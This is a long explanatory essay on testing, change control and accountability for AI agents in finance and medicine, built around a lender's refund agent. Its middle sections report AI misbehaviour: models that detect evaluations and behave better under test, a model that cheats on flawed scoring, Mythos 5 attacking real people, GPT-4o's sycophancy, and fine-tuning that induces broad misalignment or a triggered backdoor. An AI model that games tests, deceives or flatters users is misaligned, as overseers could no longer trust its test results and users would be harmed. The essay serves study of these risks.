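Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the true rate. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of change in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. But overall it was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Its worst forecast was of how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

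Rare disasters are harder to catch. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Agents are also harder to replay than chatbots, because a tester can't let an unreleased agent make real payments.

The lender could use the same idea on a small scale by running last year's 50,000 refund requests through the new agent, connected to a copy of the ledger. If staff found no serious errors, the 3/p rule would support a rate of serious errors below about one in 17,000, as long as next year's customers resemble last year's. They may not, because people write differently once they know software is reading their messages, and some will try to deceive it.

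### The same request, different answers

People often say AI is different because it can give two different answers to the same question. Developers can turn off the random choice that causes some of this variation by making the model always pick the most likely next piece of text, but the answers may still differ.

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published an experiment on why this happens. Its researchers turned off the random choice and put the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, a figure that Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) also cites. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave "New York City".

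The answers differed because computers round each result when they add, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. A server that runs a generative model handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. Willison (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that varying load on the server, which changes the batch size, is the main reason for differing answers. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

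The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another team built the fix into SGLang, software for running models. Morph puts the overhead at about 34%.

So this kind of variation is an engineering choice rather than a basic property of AI, and ordinary software has it too. One fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine appeared only when the operator typed quickly, because two parts of the program then ran in the wrong order. A lender that runs its own model could make the answers repeatable, which would help an auditor reconstruct a disputed refund, but a lender that rents a model depends on the supplier to do this.

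Repeatable answers would not make the agent much easier to test, though, because a customer who worded the same request differently could still get a different reply.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can also sometimes detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Every calculation so far depends on the system behaving in use as it did in the trials, and a model that can detect testing may not do so.

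On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers the possibility doesn't necessarily believe it or act on it, so readers can infer little from this figure alone about how far the results were wrong.

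Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic's investigators count the test conversations in which awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) gives the share as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

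Counting how often models mention being tested is less reliable. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, as Forkast reports. The newer model may notice tests less often or just mention them less often. The problem also extends beyond a few American companies. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

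Part of the explanation is that many tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each set of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and other features of the format made the tests recognisable. GPT-5.2 labelled the replayed conversations as tests no more often than it did real ones.

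Suppose the refund agent passes 30,000 trials, but recognises 99% of them as tests and takes more care when it does. Only the other 300 show how it will treat real customers. They support a claim that its failure rate is below one in 100, whereas all 30,000 would have supported one in 10,000. If the agent behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, all the trials still count. The lender needs to know how much the agent's behaviour changes, and the evidence on that is mixed.

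peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. When a line at the start stated that the situation was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, which would normally suggest a more honest model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice's impression was that it exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. This was a few days' work and peralice calls it very tentative, but a company that chose a model by its benchmark score could make exactly this mistake.

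Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and naming the right purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from naming a wrong one. The models with the largest gaps were also the ones that most often guessed the purpose wrong. Because the error can go in either direction, a tester can't correct it by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

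Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think that nothing is real. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of the test. Independent review, the third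 support of assurance, worked here to the extent that a second organisation questioned the developer's reading of the results, but it could not settle the disagreement.

### The Volkswagen comparison

Volkswagen had already sold diesel cars that met emissions limits only under test, because their software recognised when they were being tested. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of diesel cars on the road and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, although the same model had passed its laboratory tests. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the US and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

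Investigators could trace that behaviour to the people who designed it, and the software did the same thing in every test. No developer of a generative model is known to have written such a function. Models appear to get better at recognising tests as their general ability increases, but this varies from one version to the next, and recognising a test does not always change what a model does. A regulator would probably not find an engineer responsible for the behaviour, and a reviewer could not remove it by deleting a section of code.

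This supports the distinct principles view better than variable output does, because an honest developer can follow every testing rule and still get misleading results. But regulators dealt with the emissions scandal partly by changing the evidence they accept. Since 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass a test on the road as well as in the laboratory, and the road test would be useful even if nobody had cheated. The equivalent for AI is to compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real work, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The lender has an easier task than a regulator of frontier models, because a wrong refund costs little and will usually show up in the ledger. It can start the agent on a small share of real requests, have staff check every decision, and compare the error rate with the one in the tests.

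## Managing change after release

Even if the refund agent does well in its tests and its trial on real requests, those results apply to the version the lender tested. Within a year someone will probably reword the agent's instructions, edit the notices it reads or move it to a newer model, any of which could change its behaviour. Organisations have long used a routine called change control to stop alterations to ordinary software from causing harm.

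### From request to rollback

NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021) sets out a detailed version of the routine. If the lender wanted its ledger to charge late fees on the 35th day instead of the 31st, the main steps would be:

1. **Request.** A manager asks for the change, and staff record the request.
2. **Impact assessment.** An engineer works out which parts of the ledger, and which other systems, use the date of the fee.
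3. **Test.** Staff try the change on a copy of the ledger.
4. **Approval.** Someone other than the requester decides whether to go ahead. For an important system, this is usually a board of several people.
5. **Release.** Authorised staff install the change, check the installation, update the records and tell the people affected.
6. **Rollback.** If something goes wrong, staff restore the previous approved version, which they have kept.

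Organisations can approve some routine types of change in advance. In an emergency they can make a change at once and review it afterwards.

The impact assessment limits how much testing a change needs. The engineer can search the code for everything that uses the fee date, test those parts thoroughly and spend little time on the rest. This routine assumes that someone who knows what changed can work out how far the effects will reach, and that somebody asks for each change. Both assumptions are less reliable for AI.

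### A fixed model in a changing world

The lender's credit-scoring model can drift, losing accuracy as conditions change, even if no one modifies it. Suppose the model sorts 10,000 approved loans into three bands of risk. Interest rates then rise, and borrowers with large debts start to default more often.

| Band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
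|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5,000 | 2% | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| Medium risk | 3,000 | 5% | 7% | 150 | 210 |
| High risk | 2,000 | 9% | 15% | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4.3% | 6.1% | 430 | 610 |

The lender has 180 (42%) more defaults than it expected. With accurate estimates, the lender's 10% limit on the chance of default would probably have excluded most of the high-risk band.

Banks often watch for drift with the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each band now (aᵢ) with the share when analysts built the model (eᵢ):

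PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

If the shares moved from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 40%, the index would be about 0.24, just below the 0.25 that analysts commonly treat as a sign of a major shift. But in the example above the shares have not moved, so the index is zero. The lender can detect the problem only by comparing predictions with defaults, which take months to appear. It also never finds out whether the applicants it declined would have repaid, so it could easily miss drift that made the model too strict.

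Nobody files a change request when interest rates rise, so the lender has to review the model on a schedule or whenever a measure, such as the default rate in one band, crosses a limit. Banks are used to this, but other industries are less prepared. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after release, notes that the adverse-event database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy because it is not a reportable event.

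### When the supplier changes the model

If the refund agent's software is set to use the supplier's "latest" model, the supplier can replace that model overnight, and the lender may find out only from customers' complaints. The usual precaution is version pinning, which means setting the software to use one dated version.

Pinning a version keeps the trained model the same, but the supplier may still change the filters, hidden instructions or servers around it. The supplier can also withdraw the version. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview from its API.

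A contract can require the supplier to give notice of a change, describe it, and keep the old version running alongside the new one for a set period. The description may still be incomplete, because the supplier may not know every way the new model behaves differently. A small customer will often have to accept the supplier's standard terms. If the lender ran an open model on its own computers, it could keep the same version for as long as it liked, but that version's weaknesses would remain.

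While both versions are available, the lender can run them on the same past requests. Suppose each version gets 500 of 50,000 requests wrong, but only 200 of those are the same requests. The error rate is still 1%, yet the new version gets 300 requests wrong that the old one got right. If most of those came from bereaved customers, the lender would want to know before it switched. Staff should therefore compare the totals and also read the cases where the two versions gave different results.

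Makers of medical devices have the same problem. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a supplier's model may determine when a device refuses a request or how it presents an answer, while the manufacturer can see little of how the model works. The manufacturer could check for unannounced changes by repeating a fixed set of tests every night. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, asked the FDA in 2024 whether this would be enough, according to its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Nightly tests would catch a large change quickly, but only in behaviour that the tests cover.

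### A narrow change with wide effects

A lender might also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the lender's own examples. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that narrow fine-tuning can have effects far outside its subject. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw it didn't mention. The examples contained nothing about ethics, people or AI.

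They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, and the rate was lower on a wider set. For instance, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave a user dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

In one comparison, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a computer security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. An engineer who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful training set from the harmless one. In another experiment, the model misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the request, so tests without that phrase would have found very little misbehavior.

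Later researchers got similar results by fine-tuning three families of open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that training one very small addition to a model can be enough to cause the effect, and that affected models may still refuse direct requests for harmful help. A lender that retested only those refusals after fine-tuning could conclude that nothing had changed.

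In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed that the model learns to act like the sort of character who would write such code, and that this affects its other answers. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters, and fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened it. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated test questions, which would also help to explain the spread. None of the training schedules they tried made the model clearly better behaved without also making it learn the narrow task less well.

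Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. With more work, such predictions might become a form of impact assessment. At present, a company that fine-tunes a model has to test it again as if it were new, including on subjects the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

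On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A week later OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the software developer Willison likened to a good report on a service outage. The model update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

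The updated model generally did well in automated tests, including tests of behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But some of the expert staff who tried the model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. Managers gave more weight to the favourable results than to these impressions and released the model, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

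Staff monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then made several changes to its process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is only testers' judgement.
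- Release tests now include sycophancy.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had expected this one to be subtle and did not actively announce it, so a company whose staff relied on ChatGPT had little warning.

Some of this failure has nothing to do with AI. OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for that requirement. Aviation engineers trace each requirement to a test to find such gaps. Managers in many industries have also preferred good figures to an expert's unease. The less familiar difficulty is that OpenAI could not say for certain which of its several training changes had caused the problem.

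### CrowdStrike's update

Software updates involving human-written rules can cause widespread disruption. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million of them went into a loop of restarts. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that the outage took television stations off the air, disrupted flights and led hospitals to cancel appointments.

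CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 pieces of information the file required Falcon to examine and the 20 that the program supplied. Falcon crashed the computer when it tried to read the 21st. The mismatch had existed since February, but testers missed it because their test cases, like the earlier files, accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program never had to read it. A separate checking program was built on the assumption that all 21 pieces would be available, so it approved the new file.

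Falcon also contains AI models, but the faulty file was not part of them. CrowdStrike classed such files as configuration data rather than code and did not release them in stages. It now does, and it has added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. Customers can now choose when and where to install these files.

A small change can have huge effects even in software without a generative model. Rollback was in some ways harder for CrowdStrike than for OpenAI. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% to be back online.

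A release to a few thousand computers would almost certainly have exposed CrowdStrike's fault, because a crash is obvious. OpenAI did try its update on a small number of users, but their reactions favoured releasing it. A retailer testing a web page that tricks people into buying more could be misled in the same way, so the problem is not unique to AI, but it will happen more often with systems meant to give people answers they like. CrowdStrike could also find the exact fault and prevent it from recurring, whereas OpenAI could restore the old model and add a test but had no single line of code to correct.

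### Approving future changes in advance

The FDA has adapted change control for AI more fully than most regulators. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency traditionally assessed a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same. Manufacturers usually had to submit a new application for a significant change. That approach suits a hip implant, but it discourages manufacturers from retraining a model even when new data would improve it.

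In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often it expects to make updates. It also states whether software will make the change automatically and whether every device will get it.
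- **A modification protocol.** This covers the data, the method of retraining, the tests and pass marks, and how the manufacturer will install each update, inform users and monitor the results.
- **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect, and explains how it will reduce the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects real emergencies about as well as before. The manufacturer can release the retrained model if it passes the agreed tests. But if the new model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer must apply again before advertising that ability, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

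*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a system that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, was updated under a plan. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original and do no worse for particular groups of patients.

These plans suit predictive models with one purpose, a stable type of input, a result that someone can check, and an owner who controls the training. Typical changes include retraining on more data of the same kind and adding a camera that meets a stated specification. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

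A device built on a rented generative model is a poor fit for a plan in which the manufacturer must describe specific changes in advance, because the supplier decides what those changes will be. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* adds that a plan requires a documented process of training and updating, which suppliers of closed models often do not reveal. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how manufacturers could detect and respond to suppliers' updates, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. One idea is a voluntary, confidential file in which the supplier would give the FDA details of its model and commit to reporting updates. The FDA has not yet adopted any of this as policy.

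The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

The FDA's plans keep the principle that significant changes to a device need approval, but the approval comes earlier and covers a range of changes. Organisations already approved routine software changes in advance in a similar way, and the 2022 law covers medical devices in general, not only those with AI. This is good evidence for the AI-specific controls view, at least for predictive models.

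The lender could write a plan of this kind for its credit-scoring model. Analysts would refit the model every quarter using the same fields, and release the new version only if predicted and actual defaults agreed closely in every band. The lender could approve far fewer changes in advance for the refund agent. Lowering the £200 limit would be safe enough, because ordinary software enforces it and the main effect would be more cases for staff. But a new model or a reworded instruction would have to pass the full set of tests again.

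## Who answers for the outcome

Somebody has to decide whether a new version of the lender's refund agent has done well enough in testing, and the agent will still treat some customers wrongly, however careful the tests are. In UK finance, regulators can require a named manager to justify that decision. This kind of accountability works well for software that people specify and control, but it is harder to apply to a system that acts by itself in ways its owner cannot fully predict.

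### A name and a standard of conduct

UK regulators have applied the Senior Managers Regime to banks since 2016, and they extended it to most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities listing the areas they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only after proving that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and within the rules.

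In its guidance on "reasonable steps", the FCA compares a manager's conduct with what a competent manager would have done at the time, without hindsight. A manager who took reasonable steps is not at fault just because a system failed, but using a supplier does not excuse a failure to take them.

The regulators have told MPs that firms do not need a separate senior role for AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In many firms the head of operations is responsible for technology and the head of risk for risk controls. But the law firm doubts that this would free other managers of responsibility. At the lender, the director in charge of customer service would probably answer for wrongful refunds even if the IT department had chosen and installed the agent.

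### The fine for TSB's chief information officer

TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed for many customers and all 550 branches had problems. TSB did not return to normal until December, and it paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the Bank of England. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness, fined TSB £48.65 million. In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled.

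The PRA fined Abarca for how he supervised a supplier, not for the technical problems themselves, which its *Final Notice* (2023) attributes largely to configuration, capacity and coding. The supplier, SABIS, was a technology business in the same group as TSB and built the platform with help from its own suppliers. Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS.

About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and parts of the letter described what SABIS and its suppliers expected to do rather than what they had done. Abarca told the bank in a single paragraph that he was satisfied with SABIS's confirmation, and the board's papers did not include the letter. He had not checked whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' assurances, or made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after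 the services that went live early had problems.

The case helps show what "reasonable steps" means. A manager has to find out what a supplier has actually tested, look again when early results are bad, and question assurances before passing them to the board. The lender's director would have the same duties if an AI company wrote to say its new model was ready for customer service. But TSB could have pressed a company in its own group for evidence, while the supplier of a rented model may refuse to disclose how it trained or tested it. The director would then have to rely on the lender's own tests, give the agent less power, or use something else.

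### Where the regime comes under pressure

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, a senior FCA official, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) draws on 140 written submissions and describes five roles a person can have when working with AI. The table applies these roles to refunds.

| Human role | Example at the lender | How the Senior Managers Regime copes, according to Mills |
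|---|---|---|
| Operator | A clerk asks AI to summarise a complaint | Works effectively |
| Collaborator | A clerk and AI work through the account together | Works effectively |
| Consultant | AI recommends a refusal and the clerk decides | Works effectively, but the clerk may need to challenge the AI |
| Approver | AI prepares a payment and the clerk authorises it | Grows more complex: accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
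| Observer | AI pays refunds within a limit and staff monitor the results | Comes under pressure: it is hard to show meaningful human control |

One system can involve more than one role. The lender's staff are observers when the agent pays refunds of up to £200 and approvers when it refers larger refunds to them.

For the observer role, Mills concludes that accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise". The regulator can still find a manager's name in the Statement of Responsibilities. But if the agent makes thousands of decisions a day and its behaviour drifts, the manager will find it harder to show that anyone was in control. Mills also warns of a possible gap between the results of AI decisions and the regulator's ability to identify who was responsible in practice. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that accountability remains clear, unless "clear" means only that the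 Statement names someone.

Other parts of the UK framework come under pressure sooner. Mills expects the rules on operational resilience to grow more complex even when people use AI only as a tool, because many firms depend on the same few suppliers. By the approver stage, one supplier's failure could disrupt many firms at once, and no manager at a single firm could prevent that. The Treasury can designate suppliers as "critical third parties", which puts the services they provide to the financial sector under direct regulatory oversight. Each firm remains responsible for managing a supplier's failure.

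Mills's table is a forecast based on expert judgement, not a count of cases in which the regime failed. No firm that responded wanted a different model of accountability, although firms have an interest in keeping rules they already know. The respondents wanted guidance on how to comply as they automate more, including what counts as reasonable steps. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify this.

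### How much is reasonable?

The FCA's page on agentic AI, published on 24 November 2026, did not change who is responsible. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms should be able to show that they know how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls those risks require, both in real time and under stress.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A firm needs a way to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider its potential liability for accepting a payment instruction from an agent. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, such as approving each transaction or setting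 limits in advance. A customer who sets limits in advance observes transactions instead of approving each one, so a refund could be disputed when no person on either side made the decision.

The list sets out what directors should understand, but not how much testing or monitoring is enough. Lawyers had complained about that before the page appeared. David Rundle wrote in an Investment Week opinion piece of 18 November (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026) that the FCA's October guide shed little light on what the regulator expects. Early in the year, Addleshaw Goddard thought that past cases on IT systems answered part of the question. They suggest that managers should examine how a tool will be used, what it depends on, how staff tested it and how it performs afterwards. The firm considered this incomplete because some AI systems replace human decisions altogether.

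Its lawyers illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical manager who introduces an AI tool after a successful trial. Advisers have warned that the tool will sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the firm has taken imperfect precautions. The average decision time falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same result sooner, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The lawyers see strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but they think this is open to dispute under the current rules.

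The example leaves out the facts that would probably decide the case. A manager who could have detected the failures within a week, or could have sent the riskiest cases to staff, is in a much weaker position than one who could do neither. A regulator would ask about the same facts if ordinary software had failed, so the principle has not changed. But there is no accepted standard of evidence for agents. Engineers and regulators have had decades to work out how to test a payments system adequately, and very little time to do the same for agents.

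### What a company's directors must oversee

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty to oversee the company's main risks. The leading recent case on this duty involved Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in its products killed three people and led to a total recall that nearly bankrupted the company, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). A shareholder sued the directors, and a lower court dismissed the claim.

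The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) revived directors' duty of oversight. As Gibson Dunn (2019) explains, directors must try in good faith to set up a reasonable system for monitoring and reporting the company's central compliance risks. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical". Its managers reported to the board on operations, but they chose whether to mention food safety. According to JD Supra, the court thought the duty would be a "chimera" if such a discretionary system were enough.

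The ruling let the case continue without finding the directors liable. In 2021 a Delaware judge similarly allowed a claim against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The shareholders alleged that the board had no regular way to monitor aircraft safety. Oversight duties can therefore already apply to ordinary software if a company's central risk depends on it.

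An inventory, an approval process and an audit trail may not satisfy the same duty for AI. Erpenbach argued in *Board Oversight of AI* in July 2026 that these controls can stay in perfect order while the system's role changes. Staff may start to treat a tool's advice as the decision. A model that the company approved for summarising documents may begin to rank them. A supplier's update may change how a system behaves without anyone reopening the original approval. Erpenbach wants boards to check periodically that a system still does the job they approved, and to approve it again when it gets a major update or a new connection.

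This is good advice, but Erpenbach does not discuss Delaware law, and a board could ignore the advice without breaking that law. The Delaware test is whether the directors tried in good faith. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes a well-known description of such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. A board that received regular but outdated reports on its AI would probably not be liable unless it had ignored warnings. The UK test of reasonable steps is stricter, as Abarca's case shows. The problem existed before AI, as in Robodebt, but general-purpose models make it more common because staff can easily give them new tasks.

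### An airline and its chatbot

Individual managers may have defences that their company lacks. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did, but the airline refused his application because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

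Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, an old legal ground that covers careless false statements, and awarded CA$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

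The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a generative model. The tribunal did not need that information, or a new principle, to hold the company responsible for what its chatbot said, and the lender should expect the same if its agent promises a refund. The case is an example of liability more than accountability, since nobody had to explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer.

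### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think paying compensation leaves out something important. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about it and have enough control over what it does. The makers and users of ordinary machines usually meet this condition. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict. If it then causes harm, neither had the required control, and blaming the machine makes no sense, so nobody is responsible.

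Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias had described only one of several problems. They distinguish four:

- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame for the harm, as in the example of the tool that fails in 5% of cases.
- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain their own actions to one another. A clerk who followed the agent's advice may be unable to tell a customer why.
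- **Public accountability.** Citizens cannot get an explanation from the officials or institutions that made a decision about them.
- **Active responsibility.** The people who design and use a system do not know what they are supposed to prevent, or lack the skill or motivation to prevent it.

They also argue that learning machines are only one cause. Others are poor organisation, unclear law and badly designed jobs, all of which people can change. Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and at least one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. The Senior Managers Regime provides part of this control by telling managers what they must prevent before anything goes wrong.

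Critics of Matthias reply that people can be responsible for a mistake without being able to predict it. A dog owner can't predict when the dog will bite but knows that dogs sometimes do. Likewise, a director who knows that the refund agent is unpredictable, and connects it to the payment system anyway, has made a decision that she can explain and defend. Other critics doubt that a gap would matter much. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) cites Königs as arguing that existing institutions can handle the uncertainty, and Tigard as preferring to ask what people must do to put things right.

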